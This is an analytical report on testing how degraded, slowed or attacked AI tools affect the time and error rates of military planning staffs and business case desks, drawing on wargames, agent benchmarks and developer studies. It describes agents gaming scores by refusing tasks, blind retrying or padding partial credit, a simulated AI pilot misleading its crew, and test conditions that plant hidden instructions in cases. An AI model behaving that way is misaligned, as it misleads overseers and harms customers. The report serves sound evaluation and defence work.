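Producing these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff arrives at an order it can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and cutting this step to one minute would shorten the process by 7%. The other steps could speed up too, but an operator can't assume they will.

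In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team used the tools to complete five or six assignments in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one person's estimate, after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

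Linking tools lets an error in one affect the next. If three tools each give a valid result 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three results are valid about 73% of the time. A checker who sees only the final plan would have to trace a fault back through software from three different companies.

### Planning staffs with AI

Three captains on the staff of a US Army brigade describe a less artificial trial in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their brigade used AI tools at a large training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, to help write three complete operations orders. Each order took about 23 hours. In one case, a planning officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed the discussion. Another tool turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's standard format within half an hour.

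The captains write that most brigade staffs are considerably slower at such exercises, but they had no comparison group and did not time their own staff without AI. They were also writing about a method they had introduced themselves. The 23 hours are therefore good evidence of what one well-prepared staff can do with AI, but much weaker evidence of how much time the AI saved.

The AI's drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed lines on the map and made-up names for places where troops were to coordinate. Some travel-time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors. If they had missed a travel-time error, the planners would have lost no time, but one unit might have waited an hour for another at a meeting point.

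Delay in a headquarters also takes time from the units below it. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two-thirds for its subordinates. A brigade that plans for 23 hours in a 69-hour period leaves its battalions 46. If the AI failed and planning took 30 hours, they would have 39. Battalions that applied the same rule would have a little over two hours less for their own planning and would leave their companies nearly five hours less.

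The exercise took place on unclassified networks with reliable connections, and the captains warn that an enemy would try to take those connections away. They advise staffs to rehearse without the tools, which would also help against the loss of skill discussed earlier.

### When AI slows a decision

A plausible recommendation can delay a staff because people stop looking for alternatives. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about operations in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. One team used Donovan, an AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan.

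Donovan's first plan ignored resource limits but looked sound, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised it would not work. Even then, one objected that "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf write that this deference delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

If opportunities last 30 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, only 37% would still be open by the time the players saw the problem. The players' 30-minute delay doesn't measure how much time the team lost because of the AI, since nobody knows how long the same team would have taken to find a workable plan alone.

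Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise earlier that month in which Army students wrote a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students did not consider Taiwan, and the AI did not suggest it. The omission delayed no one, and it came up only because the lead facilitator commented on it.

They take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. That is far too broad a conclusion to draw from one exercise with a long-outdated model. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from both games anecdotal. The first game is more useful as an account of how people behave, because a better model can still be wrong and people will probably trust it even more.

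Experts at a Carnegie Endowment workshop also found reasons why AI might slow decisions down. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes the workshop, where the experts considered a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely results. They immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, which gave them one more set of views to weigh.

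The experts also expected opponents' use of AI to take up time. In one part of the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to determine whether it was real while the public demanded a response, and proving it false might not end the pressure.

The workshop can't show how long such delays would last, because nobody timed it and the assistant was hypothetical. It also doesn't contradict DASH, because the decisions were different. DASH's battle managers made the same limited kind of decision many times, and the organisers had criteria for a valid answer, whereas a president deciding whether to break a blockade has one decision to make and no way to test the advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that slower decisions might sometimes be better, for example if the AI raises options the group would have missed, but that the United States could also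 lose the initiative.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, describes older laboratory experiments in which three-member teams flew a simulated drone. In one, teams with a synthetic teammate tended to process targets more slowly than all-human teams, and the synthetic teammates were slower to respond to changes. Another found that such teams performed about as well as human novices, but their members volunteered less information to one another. That synthetic teammate used a model of human thinking much older than today's language models, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But a team can still lose time if its AI shares information only when asked.

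### Degradation written into the rules

Military planners can study the consequences of degraded AI without degrading a real system. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) did this at RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* by adapting a commercial tabletop game. Players fought a battle between a US company and a Russian company, each with roughly a hundred or more soldiers, in a baseline game and in a game with AI.

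The researchers changed the rules and the statistics that determine who hits whom to cover remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and crewed vehicles with AI that helped the crew understand their surroundings. The new rules also covered countermeasures such as jamming. Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, remotely operated ones had distinct weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit. Players used the robotic vehicles to scout ahead and often as bait, and changed how they used them as they discussed the vehicles' limits.

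Such a game shows how people respond to a loss, but it can't show how large the loss would be in reality, because the designers choose its size. Suppose the rules make a jammed vehicle miss one turn in three, and the side with the robots loses. The players have learned that missing a third of its turns is enough to lose that battle, but not whether a real jammer would cause one missed turn in three or one in thirty. The journal version, *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), calls the AI capabilities "postulated" and notes that some of the vehicles could attack without human intervention, which the Army did not plan to allow.

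Designers can make better use of an assumed loss by varying it. If the side with the robots wins when it misses one turn in ten but loses when it misses one in five, engineers know to test that range with real equipment.

An Army exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, also assumed its most important number, the attacker's speed relative to the defenders'. Executives from 14 technology companies discussed a fictional 2027 crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions, without a detailed simulation of the attacks. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* calls it a tabletop exercise.

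The general in charge of the Army's cyber command left with a list of 19 points, none of them a product to buy. The main point was that the Army needed to decide when AI agents may act without waiting for a person. The exercise may have been a good way to raise that question, but it provides no evidence of how much delay human approval would cause, because it assumed from the start that people would be too slow.

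*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game that came closer to an experiment on degraded AI. Players advised a US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon system. The organisers randomly told teams that the system's accuracy was high or low and that its military crew had more or less training, then recorded which responses the players chose. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in choices to the stated accuracy. But the players knew about the low accuracy in advance, so they did not have to discover it while using the system.

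Some wargamers object to taking measurements from games. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), three members of the US Naval War College's wargaming department argue that wargames aren't predictive and don't yield precise measures of effectiveness. They value games for what people say and decide when something unexpected happens. They worry that computer models make results look more exact than they are, because players can argue with a human umpire but tend to accept a number from a machine.

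This is a strong objection to counting wins, losses or sunk ships as data, since umpires and rules produce them. It applies less to the time players spend, because they are real people doing real work. If a staff takes 40 minutes to notice that a tool is giving bad advice, the delay is real even though the war is simulated. A game can therefore measure a delay and assume its consequences, or assume a delay and explore its consequences, but readers should know which it did.

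Even when a wargame measures delay in minutes, it needs enough teams to detect a difference reliably. If teams' times typically differ from the average by about five minutes (one standard deviation), a study needs roughly 17 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-minute delay, and few wargames involve that many. Players may also be more patient with a faulty tool than they would be if lives were at stake.

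### Measured gains and missing losses

DASH measured what battle managers gained from AI that worked as intended, with its developers on hand to fix it. A staff that became seven times as fast with AI wouldn't necessarily slow down by the same factor without it. As with any fallback, the staff may have lost practice or people, and they first have to realise that something is wrong. Their plans may also depend on the faster pace.

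A hypothetical staff takes 16 minutes to make a decision by hand and 2 minutes with AI. When the AI degrades, the staff spends 10 minutes trying to make sense of its output, then gives up and starts again by hand.

| Condition | Response time | Share of randomly lapsing opportunities caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI working | 2 minutes | 94% |
| No AI | 16 minutes | 59% |
| AI degraded | 26 minutes | 42% |

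A trial like DASH would measure the difference between the first two rows, which is 35 percentage points. More data on those rows would not reveal the loss from degradation, which is 52 points. That loss would be only 35 points if the staff recognised the problem at once and could still work well by hand.

An Army exercise in which an opposing force jammed a brigade's network suggests that such wasted effort is real. According to Breaking Defense (2026), soldiers who knew the enemy was jamming them turned on their sensing equipment to deal with it. When the opposing force only degraded the systems, the soldiers thought their equipment was faulty and tried to repair the network, which distracted them from the fight and delayed data. One officer involved said that degrading a system was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a brigade finds workarounds when an outage lasts.

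This evidence concerns a communications network and includes no times, so it can't fill in the last row of the table. It does suggest that a partial failure, which people are slower to recognise, can do more harm than a complete one. In April and May 2026, engineers tested the U.S. Army's new command network with simulated jamming at another exercise, Ivy Mass, in Colorado. The Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes an emulator that reproduces poor and intermittent connections across several networks. Similar equipment could presumably also interrupt an AI tool that depends on such networks.

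A search of the web and two databases of research papers found no public wargame in which the organisers degraded an AI tool and timed the staff using it. The search was not exhaustive, and a military that had run such a game might well keep the results secret, since they would show an enemy where to attack.

The closest laboratory study is *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, in which crews operated a simulated drone with what they took to be an AI pilot. The pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary. The researchers made displays fail, had the pilot give wrong information or behave oddly, and once staged a hijacking in which the pilot misled the crew about the drone's destination. The hijacking happened only in the final mission, so the researchers concentrated on the other failures. A human actor can reproduce a fault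 at the same moment for every crew, which is hard with a real AI system. However, the actor may not fail in the ways a language model does.

The Air Force could probably run the missing comparison with equipment it already has. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a July 2026 DASH round in which software tracked how crews carried out each step with and without the companies' tools, but it gives no times. A third set of trials, with a tool that had become slow or unreliable without warning, would let the Air Force compare the loss from a degraded tool with the gain from a working one, for the same crews and tasks.

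## How to test a deployed agent for time and errors together

An operator doesn't need to stage a wargame to run the comparison that DASH left out. It can copy its own system, degrade the copy in controlled ways and time its staff as they deal with the results. It also has to audit the finished work for errors, because a team that stops checking the system's output will look fast even if it misses them.

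### Setting up the test

The operator first defines the service and sets limits on lateness and errors. On the 80-case desk, the service is a correct decision on each claim or invoice, delivered to the person who needs it. The operator might require that no case be more than two hours late and that fewer than one decision in a hundred be wrong. An operator who sets these limits after the test will be tempted to choose ones the desk has already met.

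The tester then chooses which failures to cause, using past cases and making no real payments.

| Condition | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing |
| Attack | One case in fifty contains a hidden instruction |
| Slowdown | The agent takes 72 seconds a case instead of 36 |
| Outage | The agent stops for an hour |
| Plausible wrong output | One decision in fifty has a wrong amount or payee |

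The wrong outputs have to be rare, because people search differently when errors are common. If one output in fifty is wrong, an eight-hour session contains only about 13 errors, so the desk needs several sessions in this condition.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, supports testing a wide range of failures. It defines AI corruption to include accidental as well as deliberate causes, and missing as well as misleading results. It also advises testers to make a model fail on purpose and check whether its monitoring software detects the failure. The desk can use the same method to test whether its staff notice.

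The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. They ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with a fault, using the same random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run) for both. In the main experiment, the remote system carried out the agent's action, but the agent never received confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time.

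Agents that simply retried repeated the action in 53.3% of their faulted runs, for example by charging a customer twice. Retrying caused no duplicates when the connection failed before the action took place. Most of these figures come from two small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing faults in advance and measuring recovery during the run. A final pass or fail doesn't record when a run went wrong or whether the agent missed a chance to recover. The book also cites earlier work in which a fault's effect changed over successive failures, so a single test may mislead.

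The tester next assigns the conditions at random, preferably by session rather than by case, because one slow case delays every case behind it. Sessions should have a similar mix of cases and similar staffing, and each should start with an empty queue. Random order keeps the same condition from always benefiting from practice, as may have happened in DASH 1. Staff should know that a test is under way but not which condition they are in.

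Software can record when each case arrives, when the agent gives a usable answer, when a reviewer opens and decides the case, and when the result goes out. The tester also records when staff first notice a problem and when they switch to manual work and back. Person-minutes need a separate record, because a case can wait an hour for two minutes of work.

Auditors then check finished cases without knowing which condition produced them. Their sample has to include cases the agent settled alone. Auditors miss errors too, so the tester can add some known errors to measure how many they catch. Lijo points out that an audit that misses the same share of errors in every condition will shrink the measured difference between conditions, but can't create one.

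The session ends when the backlog is gone. If staff switch to manual work at once, a one-hour outage leaves 40 cases waiting, and the desk needs two more hours to clear them. The total delay is 60 case-hours, 40 of them after the agent returns. This drill fits into one shift. Because the total delay grows with the square of the outage's length, the desk can estimate that a four-hour outage would cause 16 times as much delay, if staff can keep up their pace.

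### Which average to report

Suppose a degraded agent makes a simple claim take 30 minutes instead of 10 and a complex one 110 minutes instead of 100. The tester could summarise this in at least two ways:

ratio of means = average time when degraded ÷ average normal time

mean of ratios = average of (time when degraded ÷ normal time) for each task

Together, the two claims take 110 minutes normally and 140 minutes when the agent is degraded. The ratio of means is 140 ÷ 110 = 1.27, so the work takes 27% more time. The mean of ratios is (3.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 2.05, an increase of 105%. A manager planning staff hours needs the 27% figure. The 105% figure is closer to what a typical claimant notices because it weights short and long cases equally.

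A third summary, the geometric mean ratio, is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. Here it gives an increase of 82%. Researchers often get this ratio because they analyse the logarithm of time, which keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. Lijo gives an example in which a tool lengthens tasks according to the geometric mean but shortens them according to the ratio of means.

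METR, which evaluates AI models, reported the best-known test of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. An operator that only asks its staff how much time they lost could be just as wrong.

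The tools in the study are long out of date, so the 19% is no guide to current AI. But METR published its data, and Lijo reanalysed them.

| Summary | Adjusted for expected task length | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% longer | 23% longer |
| Ratio of means | 24% longer | 34% longer |

The adjustment matters because the AI group happened to get slightly longer tasks. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106. The two adjusted figures differ mainly because times varied more when AI was allowed. All four figures are correct summaries of the same 246 tasks, and METR reported both the 34% and the 19%. A tester should choose one summary before seeing the data and name it in the headline.

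None of these averages shows how often AI helped. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A person who repeats a task remembers it from the first attempt, but a software agent can repeat it from a fresh start, as in *UndoBench*.

### Many cases, few people

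Running more cases helps less than it seems to when the same few people handle them all. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, a standard method that treated every task as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method designed for small groups raised that to 95%. Applied to METR's data, the small-group method gives an interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect, while METR's own interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

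The same problem affects tests without people. Sah and colleagues compared simple retries with a method that attaches a unique key to each action so the receiving system can ignore repeats. Recovery was 10.7 percentage points higher with the keys, but the 95% interval ran from zero to 24 points. The interval was wide despite thousands of runs because the test had only 12 different workflows and few of the receiving systems recognised the keys.

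Lijo estimates that a study of METR's size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 25%. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and correspondingly more developers. Testing whether an attack doubles a desk's handling time takes far fewer tasks.

### Runs that never finish

Most tests stop a run after a time limit, and the way testers count the stopped runs can hide the whole slowdown. Suppose ten normal runs take 20 minutes each. Under attack, six still take 20 minutes and the other four reach a 60-minute limit. If the tester drops the four unfinished runs, the average stays at 20 minutes. The median is 20 whether or not those runs are included. Counting each unfinished run as 60 minutes gives an average of 36, which is a minimum because those runs would have taken longer than 60 minutes to finish.

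The tester should report the share of unfinished runs alongside an average time that counts each of them as taking the full time limit, and should use the same limit in every condition. Survival analysis, which statisticians use to study survival after medical treatment, also has methods for such incomplete times. In live use, it is better to hand the unfinished case to a person and keep the clock running until someone decides it.

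*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a median time can mislead when it covers only successes. The researchers tested agents that find and repair faults in websites. One agent took a median of 200 seconds to detect a fault but only 68 seconds to locate its cause, even though it could not usually locate a cause before detecting the fault. As the researchers explain, the two medians cover different sets of faults. An agent can therefore look very quick if it locates the causes of only the easy faults.

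Some runs finish without recovering from a failure. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that, after some failures, continued to the end of its task with steps silently missing. The paper treats the recovery time as effectively infinite, but these runs would look ordinary in a log of finishing times.

### How many cases to audit

If the true error rate is q and errors are independent, the chance that n audited cases are all clean is:

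chance of no errors = (1 − q)^n

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, the auditors need enough clean cases to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving for n gives:

n = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if all are clean | Cases needed if one has an error |
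|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The desk's limit of one wrong decision in a hundred therefore requires 299 clean audits, which is under four hours of the desk's output. If the auditors catch only 80% of errors, they need about 375 clean audits.

The cases also have to be independent. Lijo found no errors in 140 AI-written briefs, which would put the error rate below 2.1% if the briefs were independent. But they came from only 20 sets of company accounts, so that limit is less certain. Similarly, a hundred invoices from one supplier are weak evidence about how the agent handles invoices from other suppliers. And finding no errors in ordinary cases doesn't show how the agent will handle an attacker, who will look for the cases it gets wrong.

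### People who won't work without AI

Any test of the fallback requires people to work without the agent, and METR has found it increasingly difficult to get them to do so. Its second study (METR, 2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

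METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

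An employer has an advantage over METR because it can make fallback drills part of the job. It can also assign staff the next case in the queue, so nobody can save hard cases for a day when the agent is working. METR is considering fixed tasks too, along with shorter, better-paid experiments. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. This prevents people from holding back particular tasks, but it makes recruitment harder and requires more participants.

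Evaluators can estimate time savings from records of ordinary work without a comparison group that lacks AI, but these savings may exceed the gain in productivity. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates from seven employees' sessions with a coding agent that their tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on how much more productive the employees became, since people may use an agent for tasks they would otherwise never have done. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. Similarly, if a desk's staff postpone their least important work during an outage, they lose less value than their lost hours suggest.

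### A scorecard for 100 attacks

An operator who measures time and errors in the same test can compare two defences directly. In a hypothetical test of 100 attacks, system A lets one through, and staff spend 40 minutes on each attack it blocks. System B lets three through, but staff spend only five minutes on each attack it blocks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1% | 3% |
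| Time spent on blocked attacks | 99 × 40 = 3,960 minutes | 97 × 5 = 485 minutes |
| Total if each success costs 600 minutes | 4,560 minutes | 2,285 minutes |
| Total if each success costs 6,000 minutes | 9,960 minutes | 18,485 minutes |

B saves 3,475 minutes on blocked attacks but lets two more attacks succeed. It saves time overall only if the time lost to each successful attack is less than 3,475 ÷ 2, or about 1,740 minutes (29 hours). If a successful attack could do irreversible harm, the operator should apply its limit on such harm before comparing minutes.

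The result also depends on how many attacks arrive each hour. The desk's four reviewers have 60 spare minutes between them in an hour with 15 ordinary referrals. Two blocked attacks an hour would take ten minutes of their time with system B but 80 with system A, so with A a queue would grow all day.

False alarms can matter more than the attacks. Suppose each system also handles 10,000 ordinary cases in the same period and wrongly stops 1% of them. If each false alarm takes as long as a blocked attack, A loses another 4,000 minutes and B another 500. The break-even loss per successful attack then doubles to about 3,490 minutes.

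A hundred attacks are also too few to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 3% one. The 95% intervals run from nearly zero to 5.4% for A and from 0.6% to 8.5% for B. The tester would need roughly 770 attacks on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting the difference between 40 minutes and five would take far fewer trials.

### What current tests measure

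Several recent agent tests record part of what the desk needs. Tian and colleagues had agents keep three demonstration websites running while about 60 faults arrived over an hour, and then for 30 minutes with no new faults. They measured how long the agents took to detect, locate and repair faults, the cost of running the model, and the share of actions outside the affected part of the system. They also counted the user requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, and compared the total with that from a run in which no agent intervened.

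| Agent and model | Score out of 100 | Faults repaired | Degraded requests compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Fixed rules, no model | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 150.5% |
| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 0% | 77.4% |

The score gives equal credit for grouping a fault's alerts, locating its cause and repairing it. RAG scored slightly higher than OpsMem, but its users had 50% more degraded requests than they would have had with no agent. OpsMem's users did best, even though it completed no confirmed repairs. These differences may be partly due to chance, since each agent had only one main run on each website. The comparison with no agent is still useful because it can show whether an agent makes an outage worse.

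The benchmark includes no people, so it can't measure the work an agent leaves for them. That work can easily take longer than the agent's own recovery. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* estimates that an organisation with 10,000 agent tasks a day and a 5% tool failure rate would lose about 17 minutes a day while a common type of agent recovered. If one failure in ten also needed five minutes of a person's time, staff would lose 250 minutes a day.

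US military guidance puts more emphasis on people. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, requires testers to evaluate accuracy, response time and how well people and machines work together. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers use simulation to explore degraded states safely, and survivability tests must include attacks on the AI, such as data poisoning.

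The manual's list includes "workload" but defines it as how much work the system can handle, so testers could meet that requirement without measuring anyone's time. Elsewhere, the manual calls for measuring operators' mental and physical state. The list doesn't mention recovery time or backlog, though testers must also use the measures in a companion manual. The Department of Defense has since published guidebooks for earlier stages of testing, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and one for autonomous systems.

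### How people and systems can game the scores

Skipping checks improves a time score. For example, reviewers can approve everything, and a developer can tune an agent to guess on cases it should refer to a person. An agent that refuses tasks or stops gets a good attack success rate because it doesn't carry out the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo's utility measures reveal this problem, but they don't count the minutes people spend finishing the agent's work.

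Sah and colleagues point out that a completion test that checks only the final result may pass an agent that has paid a bill twice and fail one that safely stopped to ask. Training an agent on that test will teach it to keep retrying. *UndoBench* avoids this problem by counting every action that reaches the outside system.

Partial credit can also reward activity that helps nobody. In *SRE-Marathon*, an agent called ORBIT scored 25.6 with Kimi K2.5 only by grouping alerts, without correctly locating or repairing any fault. As the load grew, the number of incident reports it produced per run rose from about 13 to 152.

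Recording time and errors together exposes most of these tricks. The audit catches skipped checks, and refusals add to the recorded human work. The tester also has to count every case that arrived, including those that staff abandoned or passed to another department. Auditors should choose their sample at random after the work is finished, or people will take more care over the cases they expect to be audited. A manager could still declare the service restored too early, so the recovery clock should stop only when the backlog reaches zero.

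### The price of human trials

Human trials are expensive. If the 1,350 tasks needed to detect a 10% effect took two hours each, paying developers METR's original $150 an hour would cost about $400,000. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) notes that tests without people are also slow and costly when researchers inject faults into live systems, because they have to repeat every combination of fault, agent and set-up. Testing three versions of an agent under five conditions, ten times each, takes 150 sessions.

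AI reviewers are far cheaper than human ones. Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer used 540 sessions in its main analysis, and all the sessions together would have cost $9.27 at list prices. Cheap trials are also easy to repeat. Partway through, Lijo found that an invisible character in three company names was making lookups fail, fixed it, and reran the 23 affected trials. With human reviewers, a tester who found such a fault halfway through might have to recruit new people.

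An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or worry about a manager's targets. Its catch rate depended partly on the mix of errors that Lijo planted. When the reviewer could make between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the wrong figures that came from another company's accounts, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

If the deployed reviewer is an AI, the test should use that AI. If the reviewers are human, AI stand-ins are most useful for finding faults in the test and deciding which conditions are worth the staff's time. The operator can then give the staff a smaller set of the same cases and compare the results. If the stand-ins catch 95% of the planted errors and the staff catch 70%, the operator should use the 70% figure for planning.
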